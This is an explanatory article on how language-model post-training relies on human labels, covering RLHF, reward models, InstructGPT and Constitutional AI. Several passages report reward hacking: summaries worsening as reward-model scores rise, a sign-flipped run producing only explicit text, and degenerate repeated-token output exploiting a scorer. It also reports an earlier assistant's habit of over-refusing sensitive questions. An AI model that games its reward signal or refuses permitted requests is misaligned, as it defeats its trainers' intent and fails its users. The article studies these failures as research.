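# How language model post-training depends on human feedback and labels

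## What pre-training leaves undone and where people enter

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first pre-train the network on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, that nobody has annotated for the purpose. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and, in recent systems, carry out long tasks with software tools. People contribute to this second stage deliberately and often for pay. They write example answers, judge the model's answers, set problems and write the grading criteria. Developers have since handed part of this work to programs and other models, while a large industry has grown up to sell more human work of this kind. Whether post-training now relies on people more or less than it used to depends on how each stage works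 and on what counts as reliance.

### Predicting the next token

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that actually comes next and adjusts the network's parameters, its numerical weights, so that this token would have received a higher probability. Over the whole collection, training lowers the quantity

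loss = − Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of France is", that position adds about 0.5 to the loss; a probability of 0.05 would add about 3. The next token in the text is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything and developers can train on trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model whose data and code are all public, describes using up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage alone.

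People also wrote the text used in pre-training. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that the labour behind the training text of 64 models would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even when priced deliberately low, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour. But most of those people were not writing to train models, and the term "human data" has a narrower sense, covering what people produce specifically for post-training.

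### How a base model treats a question

Pre-training produces a base model, which tends to treat a prompt as text to continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, a few lines of code and the question "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?" GPT-3 wrote four possible answers, lettered A to D, and stopped there. This is a reasonable continuation by the standard of pre-training, since such questions often appear in quizzes. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

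Base models continue text rather than follow instructions, and users learned to work around this. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the user types the opening of a document labeled as a 1,000-word essay instead of asking for one. This doesn't address a second problem. A base model reproduces whatever patterns its training text contains, including false and abusive ones.

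Base models vary a good deal in how often they fail to answer questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from several developers and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. When the input was only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs in the pre-training text. If so, those "base" models had already had something close to a first round of post-training.

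Ettinger and colleagues report that they deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in a 100-billion-token stage of Olmo 3's training that comes before post-training. The boundary between that stage and post-training is therefore partly a convention. When an experiment starts from a base model and reportedly uses no human examples, its results may depend partly on examples the model saw earlier.

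Even the assistant's character comes partly from pre-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that is associated with assistant-like behaviour, then steered the corresponding base models along it. The steered base models tended to complete openings such as "My job is to" in the voice of helpful kinds of people. This evidence covers only two models, but it suggests that post-training starts with a character already found in human writing and adds to it, for instance the information that the character is an AI.

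### The stages of post-training

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the case for human labels in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "To get to what humans want, [you] have to get humans in the system." The recipe he described has three steps, and most later recipes are variations on it.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers, the people developers pay to write or judge training material, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but the text now consists entirely of requests followed by suitable answers, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. After enough of these examples, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question. However, this method rewards the model for matching one particular answer token by token,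 and it provides no information about which of two different answers is better or which kinds to avoid.

Preference comparisons supply that information. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the best one. The approach suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to state as a rule, such as tact or the right amount of detail.

The developer then uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. It is usually made from the fine-tuned model. A formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeler would choose the first. Training uses this formula to push the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's.

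In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments and becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. No one judges answers during this step, and the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. A fixed set of comparisons can therefore guide training on any number of new answers, which makes the number of labels a poor measure of their influence. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

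Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook by a researcher who has built several open models this way, adds a newer kind of training in which a program computes the score, for example by comparing a final answer with a known one. This score is called a verifiable reward. People don't have to compare answers for this training, but they do have to supply problems whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3 went through fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning that included verifiable rewards. Post-training the larger version took about 9 days, compared with 47 for everything before.

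Opinions differ on how much post-training teaches. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the ground that it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that such computing figures leave out the cost of human labels. Lambert has long defended a version of the unlocking view, citing the Allen Institute for AI, which raised a small model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by changing little except its post-training. He now expects the view to hold only for light recipes, since reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing behind leading models. The dispute matters for human data because a few good examples may be enough to draw out an existing ability, while building a new one requires tasks that exercise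 it.

### Where people enter

People can enter this process at seven points.

- Choosing prompts. Someone decides which requests the model will practise on. For OpenAI's first instruction-following models the labelers had to invent them, because customers of plain GPT-3 rarely sent anything phrased as an instruction. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying out early versions.
- Writing answers. Fine-tuning needs examples of good responses, and the writer's skill sets a standard for the model to imitate.
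- Comparing answers. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has "AI trainers" who rate chats, as Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relates from a report by the news site 404 Media.
- Writing rules. Researchers write the instructions that labelers follow and settle the doubtful cases. Anthropic also post-trains its models towards a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants them to act on.
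- Building tasks. A specialist sets a problem and attaches an answer key, a software test or a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. The model can then attempt the problem thousands of times without further help from the specialist.
- Checking machine output. When a model writes the examples or does the grading, people inspect samples of its work. They also try to provoke bad behaviour; Anthropic's outside workers do safety evaluation and adversarial testing as well as comparisons.
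- Using the product. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names three such sources: conversations on which users gave feedback, for instance with a thumbs button; chats and coding sessions from users who agreed to share them; and employees' use of internal versions.

Journalists now do some of the human work in post-training, alongside general contractors. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* follows reporters who took such work, one of them for Meta.

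*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles in which a labeler might give the same label. Labelers may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as a representative group whose decision should count even when the developer disagrees. If labelers are extending the developer's judgement, the developer can test them against its own answers and overrule them. If they have authority, the developer needs a representative sample, and disagreement among labelers is not a sign of error.

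Coyne's distinction is meant to guide the design of labelling, but it also bears on whether a machine could do the labelling. A model that applies the developer's written rules consistently might extend the developer's judgement as well as a contractor would. It might also supply evidence on questions where it is accurate. Authority is harder to hand over because it depends on who took part, and a representative group has not taken part if a model only predicts its votes, even perfectly.

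### Four measures of dependence

Claims that developers depend more, or less, on human data often talk past each other because they measure different things.

The simplest measure of how much post-training depends on people is the number of human labels per model. This measure works well enough within one kind of label but badly across kinds, because a comparison that takes a minute and a rubric that takes a physician an afternoon each count as one label. Spending on human data reflects that difference, but it also changes with wages and competition for scarce experts.

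A third measure is human data's share of total development cost, though the result can depend on which costs the data is compared with. ddkang's newsletter post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the cost of human post-training data with the marginal cost of compute and finds that the human data is more expensive. The same data would look smaller next to everything a developer spends, including salaries and failed experiments.

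The fourth measure is how much worse the model would be without the labels. It comes closest to the ordinary meaning of dependence, but it is the hardest to obtain because someone has to build the model without the labels and compare. The result also depends on what replaces them. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human data to plain GPT-3. They preferred it in 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. Neither comparison included a GPT-3 trained on labels from another model, or on half as many human labels.

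A hypothetical company buys 200,000 human comparisons at $2 each for its first model. Two years later, it uses a machine to make the comparisons and pays specialists $300 per task for 10,000 tasks with rubrics. The number of items it buys from people falls by 95%, while its spending on them rises from $400,000 to $3 million.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 200,000 | 10,000 |
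| Money spent on them | $400,000 | $3 million |
| Total development cost | $20 million | $300 million |
| Labels' share of that cost | 2% | 1% |
| Points lost on a test of professional work if the company omits the labels | 10 | 25 |

The number of labels falls by 95%, while spending on them rises more than sevenfold. That spending still halves as a share of total costs, because other costs rise faster. The last row does not depend on the others. If the specialists had written tasks that the model could already do, the company would have spent the same $3 million and gained nothing.

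The count also leaves out inherited labels. If the second model learns from answers that the first one wrote, the 200,000 old comparisons still influence it, even though its column doesn't include them. Developers do train on their own models' output. For example, some of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. The summary that reports this gives the size of the text data only as "more than 10 trillion" tokens. That range covers web pages, code, machine-written text and preference data together, so an outsider cannot use it to work out the number of human labels.

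## Learning from comparisons, from 2017 to InstructGPT in 2022

Reinforcement learning needs a score for what the system does, and for many goals nobody knows how to write that score as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and simple approximations often lead to behaviour that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Having a person score every attempt would take too much time, because these systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours.

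Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge less than 1% of a system's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict those judgments. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips from a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one or two seconds. They picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't compare the two. Answers took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the system was trained to score higher on the reward model, and the team sent clips of its latest behaviour to the contractors for the next round of comparisons.

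Each game and robot task had its own score, which the researchers withheld from the system and used to check the result. With 700 comparisons per task, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score in all eight robot tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system improved substantially on most of them, but it never cleared the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human judgments worked better than the game's own score. An untrained system rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

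The researchers also tried goals that have no ready-made score. They trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that they supplied themselves in less than an hour. Labour was already a large part of the cost. For one Atari game, they estimated that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing about $25.

### How a choice becomes a score

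Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version, but two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's output changed.

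The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, then

P(labeler prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The reward model starts with poor scores, and training adjusts its weights to lower the quantity

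loss = − log P(labeler prefers the answer that the labeler actually chose)

over all the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.3 and answer B a score of 1.2. The gap is 1.1, so the formula predicts that a labeler will choose A with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 75%. The loss is −log 0.75, about 0.29, if the labeler chooses A, and −log 0.25, about 1.39, if the labeler chooses B.

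A surprising choice also changes the scores more. Each comparison pushes the two scores with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the force is 0.25 when the labeler picks A, which widens the gap, and 0.75 when the labeler picks B, which narrows it. If three in four labelers prefer A, these pushes cancel out at a gap of 1.1. The size of the gap therefore depends on how divided the labelers are. An answer that 51% of them prefer ends up only 0.04 ahead, even if the minority feels strongly, because the formula doesn't include strength of feeling.

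Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by making the average score of their labelers' own example answers zero.

People also sometimes click the wrong button, no matter how large the difference in quality. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one choice in ten is random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%, so the loss from a single comparison can't exceed about 3.

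### Why the model must stay near its starting point

Training a language model only to maximize the reward model's score works badly. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with an artificial labeler, a program that rated how positive a text was. Given the opening of a story, the trained model continued with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program had learned from real product reviews, so its ratings were unreliable for text so unlike them.

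The penalty for moving away from the starting model guards against this. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained writes answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the model being trained is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the logarithm is 6.9. The penalty is then 0.14 points with the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, and 0.69 points with the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. The average of the logarithm over the answers of the model being trained is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

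Ziegler and colleagues also give the formula for the best possible model under this objective. It multiplies the starting probability of every answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two answers, and their scores differ by 1.1, which means about three in four labelers would prefer the better one. At a β of 1, the better answer becomes three times as likely as the other. At a β of 0.1, it becomes about 60,000 times as likely, so the model would almost never give the answer that one labeler in four prefers. Real training stops well short of this optimum but shifts the model in the same direction, so a modest majority of labelers can almost completely determine how it behaves.

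Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested how far a model can be trained against a reward model before its output gets worse. They trained a series of models against the same reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the starting model, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model still predicted improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

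A coding error showed how closely a model's output follows what people reward. In one of the runs by Ziegler and colleagues, the error reversed the sign of both the score and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the text that labelers would like least while keeping it fluent. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time, and later suggested giving labelers a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

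Later methods still learn from comparisons, but in different ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), for example, trains the language model on them without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### A summariser that learned to copy

In early work on text, the number of labels needed depended heavily on the task. Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They first trained it to continue stories in a happier or more vivid style, using labelers at the data company Scale AI who chose the best of four continuations. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original in 88% of comparisons for happiness and 86% for vividness. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement over 5,000.

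Summarising was harder. The team collected 60,000 choices for each of two sources, news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, but the resulting models copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries and 71% of those in their Reddit summaries whole from the source. The Reddit model started its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

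The labelers preferred the trained models' copied summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. But for both sources, they preferred the summaries of a program that copied the first three sentences to those of the trained models.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. First, the instructions penalised false statements and didn't mention copying, which is the easiest way to avoid saying anything false. In the researchers' own check, 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased. If so, the labelers followed the instructions, but that doesn't explain why they ranked copied text so far above human-written summaries. Second, the researchers suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying, because this is a quick way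 to confirm that a summary is accurate.

The researchers had reason to doubt the labels. When two of them chose the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Researchers and labelers agreed only between 38% and 46% of the time, depending on the task (the paper's main text and appendix give different figures). Labels also had to come back quickly, because the system retrained its reward model throughout the run. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

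### Managing the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, responded mainly by changing how they worked with people. They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them. Paid training showed new labelers which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid labelers by the hour, not by the comparison, and answered their questions in a shared chat room, in office hours or on video calls. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that were easy to miss afterwards. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare labelers, and they dismissed the weakest.

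Agreement rose, with labelers now choosing the same one of two summaries as the researchers 77% of the time on a subset that both had judged. That was about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for four options.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) was published with a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such comparisons to the ones the posters had written themselves 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion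 parameters. After the researchers corrected for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' summaries about 65% of the time.

Imitation limits a model to the standard of its examples, which comparisons let it exceed. This result is therefore strong evidence for the method, but it doesn't establish that comparisons are the best use of a labelling budget. The training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Stiennon and colleagues say the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries, so nobody knows how well imitation would have done with the same effort.

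"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) measured how much additional comparisons improved the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, or three doublings, therefore added only three or four points. By this measure, most of the value came from the first several thousand labels.

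### Forty contractors and the whole range of requests

Summarization is a narrow task, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would follow any written instruction. They applied the same method to requests from OpenAI's customers and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the labels. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. They also asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge.

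The project used three datasets, one for each stage of training.

| Stage | What labelers supplied | Training prompts | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote less than the first row suggests. Some wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from each instruction by selecting different examples. The contractors' answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens.

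During reinforcement learning, the language model generated 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored them all. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, regardless of the size of the language model being trained. A version with 175 billion was less stable in training and would have needed much more compute to run.

Labelers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They still did when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. For the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers were making, training on a few tens of thousands of labeled prompts improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

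Two further comparisons help show where the gain came from. Labelers preferred the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on the example answers, which measures how much the rankings and reinforcement learning added. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets that other researchers had rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. The model trained on fewer than 13,000 example answers beat both in roughly seven comparisons out of ten. The smaller set was more useful because its tasks were closer to what customers asked for. Classification and short question answering, which are easy to grade automatically, dominate the public collections but made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

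The gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as many without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

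InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by adding a third term to the objective:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log ( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(pre-training text)

The extra term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and the constant γ sets its weight. Adding the term recovered most of the lost performance without making labelers like the answers less. Strengthening the penalty β did not work as well. InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, one version of SQuAD and translation.

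Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults probably came from the instructions to labelers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that labelers therefore favoured answers that hedge and that the reward model learned this preference. They attribute the model's acceptance of false premises to a lack of training prompts that contained them. The labelers' priorities also changed during the project, from putting helpfulness to the user first when producing training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

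### One ranking can be 36 comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank several answers at once to save time, since a labeler then has to read the prompt only once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 ranked prompts therefore yielded between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

Other papers count something else, so their totals can't be set side by side as they stand.

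| Work | What the paper counts | Number | Pairs in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | Choice between two clips | 5,500 | 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, one source of summaries | Choice of the best of four | 60,000 | 3 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Choice between two summaries | 64,832 | 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Prompt with a ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6 to 36 |

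InstructGPT used about half as many labels as the summarising project before it, going by the number in the third column, but at least three times as many if we count pairs.

Counting pairs overstates the information in a ranking, because the pairs aren't independent. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C and the third pair adds nothing. Likewise, the eight pairs of neighbours in a ranking of nine answers determine the whole order. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate judgments during training, each answer appeared up to eight times, and the reward model began to overfit after one pass through the data. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine carried the same weight as a ranking of four.

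Published totals also leave out some of the work. Ziegler and colleagues note that their figures exclude the quality-control questions and the answers of workers whose data they threw away. For a short training run, these uncounted answers can outnumber the labels the run uses.

### Comparisons go out of date

As the language model improves, its answers change, and the old comparisons represent them less well. Christiano and colleagues tested this problem by collecting all the labels at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

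For text the evidence is more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that early labels worked just as well as continuously updated ones for the two style tasks, which needed little data. For summaries, labelers preferred the model trained on continuously updated labels in about 65% of comparisons, though the researchers warn that results vary a good deal between training runs. They recommended collecting labels in batches because continuous collection had made careless labelling so hard to catch, and Stiennon and colleagues did this. Most of the rankings for InstructGPT covered answers from models that had only been fine-tuned.

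*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated both its reward model and its language model about once a week with fresh human feedback. Labelers compared two answers to a prompt and marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the company collected the two kinds of judgment separately, and for harmlessness it asked workers to write prompts that were likely to draw a harmful answer. This let Anthropic train one model on helpfulness alone and another on both, and the second was much less harmful. InstructGPT's labelers had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness within a single ranking, so its data could not separate the two.

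Bai and colleagues found that this training improved results on almost all the standard language tests they tried, and that it could be combined with training for special skills such as programming in Python. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't have to cause the losses seen in InstructGPT. They also found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain therefore requires about four times the divergence, which takes the model further from the answers that earlier labelers judged.

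A company that collects new comparisons every week continually needs labelers, so the size of its dataset on any one day doesn't measure how much it depends on people.

### Whose preferences

OpenAI described InstructGPT as aligned with human intent, but the feedback came from 40 contractors, who do not represent all of humanity. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. At least 96% of the training data was in English. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons.

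Ouyang and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, which included researchers and customers as well as labelers. The researchers' preferences shaped the data because they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases. The customers chose the prompts, but they were a narrow group. OpenAI had picked them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and so favored people the employees knew. Ouyang and colleagues say that none of these people are necessarily the right source of preferences, and claim only that the method can align a model to a chosen group.

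The InstructGPT paper also offers some evidence that the result is not specific to the 40 labelers. A second set of labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first set did. In another test, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. But the second set of labelers came from the same two suppliers as the first, and most requests had nothing to do with values. People from many backgrounds might agree that an answer about a piece of code is better than a list of quiz options, but the experiment doesn't show that they would agree about religion or politics.

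Labelers often disagreed with one another, even on this material. Two of the original labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and two of the second set agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. Some of this disagreement comes from haste or from details that one person missed. When the researchers in the summarising project discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose from 65–80% to about 95%. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

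Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing the best possible summaries in the researchers' judgment, and say they hired labelers because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. This is a clear case of what Coyne calls extension, and it justifies testing labelers against the researchers' answers. Labelers who speak for a community would need a different check and, by Coyne's account, often a different form of data. Recording only the winner of each comparison is adequate when disagreement is just noise, but a community's opinion is better recorded as the share of people on each side. Stiennon and colleagues also say that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what is good, and that developers should hire labelers from the groups the system affects.

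Later work has tried to take account of who gave each label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while the language model is learning from their labels. Their method applies when the annotator picks from a fixed list of K options, such as "toxic", "neutral" and "healthy". It treats the observed label as a mixture:

P(annotator i gives label y) = b × P(model predicts y) + (1 − b) / K

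The number b, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's estimated expertise. At 1 the formula treats the annotator's labels as the model's best guide, and at 0 as random guesses. Christiano and colleagues had used the same formula with K equal to 2 and b fixed at 0.9 for every annotator. In REALM the training program learns a separate b for each annotator, using only the labels and a record of who gave each one.

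Suppose the model gives the first of two options a probability of 0.8, but an annotator chooses the second. If that annotator's b is 0.9, the formula gives the choice a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.23. If b is 0.1, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45, or 0.47, because a near-random annotator picks either option about half the time. The expert's label affects the model's prediction about 18 times as strongly as the near-random annotator's label.

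On three sets of real labels from crowd workers, REALM was more accurate than the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average, and it ranked first in all 12 settings that Ghiasvand and colleagues tried. It works even when each item has only one label, as most of OpenAI's comparisons did, which makes a majority vote impossible. But the test conditions favoured REALM. The researchers built their training pools from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers, leaving out those in the middle, and the models were small, with at most 780 million parameters. REALM has less to correct in labels from a screened and trained workforce. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping the labelers with the poorest agreement did not improve their reward model. REALM also does not handle comparisons between free-form answers, which InstructGPT used.

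It also addresses a different problem from the one in the objection. Ghiasvand and colleagues assume that every item has a correct label and count departures from it as unreliability. A labeler whose values lead to consistently different judgments could receive a low b, and the model would then learn less from that person. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, would consider giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when the text affects that group. Other researchers have kept such disagreement as information. In jury learning, a 2022 method that Ghiasvand and colleagues contrast with their own, the developer chooses a mix of annotators to reflect a desired social perspective, and the system answers as that mix would.

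## Attempts to use fewer human labels, 2022 to 2023

InstructGPT needed tens of thousands of rankings, and Anthropic was collecting new comparisons every week. From late 2022, researchers looked for ways to train a similar assistant with less human labelling. Some had a model make the comparisons. Others trained on answers from a model that another company had already post-trained, and one team, mostly at Meta, used only a thousand carefully chosen examples. All of these approaches needed fewer new labels, but people still supplied more than the headline counts suggest.

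### Written principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic's earlier assistant gave replies like "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions because its labelers had chosen whichever answer was less harmful, which favoured refusals. To correct this with human feedback, Anthropic would have had to rewrite the labelers' instructions and collect the comparisons again. *Constitutional AI* describes a method in which a model applies the instructions in place of labelers, so researchers only have to change the wording.

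The first stage produces better answers for a model to imitate. It starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, so it helps with many harmful requests. Crowdworkers had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. A program then adds a prewritten request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer, and the assistant writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Another prewritten request asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the idea. The program repeats this cycle four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. Anthropic fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the prompts and rewritten answers, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful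 answers from the first assistant.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful than the originals. With large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well.

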